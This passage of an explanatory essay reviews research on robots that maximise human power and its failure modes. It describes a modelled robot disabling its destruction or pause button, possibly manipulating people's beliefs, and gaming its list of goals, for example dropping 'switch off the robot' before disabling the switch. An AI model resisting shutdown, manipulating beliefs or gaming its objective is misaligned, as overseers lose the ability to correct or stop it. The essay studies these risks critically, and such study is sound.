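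Their results on shutdown are more worrying. In a simple model, the robot usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently end the help it gives. It may also disable the pause button if it expects people to pause it too often or if they depend on it heavily. Somebody trying to get rid of a faulty robot would therefore face the same obstacle as with Turner and colleagues' agent, which avoids shutdown for its own reward, even though this robot avoids destruction to preserve people's power.

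An earlier paper on the same approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), warns that such a system might also manipulate people's beliefs. It leaves open whether these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power overall. But the robot judges this using its own model. If it overestimated how much it helped, it would protect itself for the wrong reason, and people might no longer be able to correct it.

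### Who decides which goals are possible?

The measure also depends on the list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal. But if every final state counts as a separate goal, so does each setting of a useless dial. If a person can choose any of 64 settings, the dial provides 6 bits of power, the same as its empowerment. The measure avoids counting useless options only if the list treats all those settings as equivalent.

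A machine that could affect the list of goals could raise its score without helping anyone. It could divide "have a cup of tea" into 1,024 goals that differ only in where the cup stands. Anyone who could reliably put the cup in any of those places would then have at least 10 bits of power. Or it could drop "switch off the robot" from the list and then disable the switch without lowering its score any further. Heitzig and Potham warn of "convenient" goal sets and models that lead to wishful thinking, and call for independent attempts to break the whole system. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also state that a robot maximising this kind of power can game its choice of goals.

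One precaution would be to fix the list outside the machine's control. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving it from the general human goals that large language models have learned from text, so that the machine doesn't need data about each individual. The list could still miss unusual goals, and the machine would have no reason to protect a person's ability to pursue a goal that isn't on it.

They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the machine learns about the person. The dial would then have very little effect. But the more the machine relied on its guesses, the more it would resemble the assistants that infer what people want, and a wrong guess could again lead it to remove an option somebody needed.
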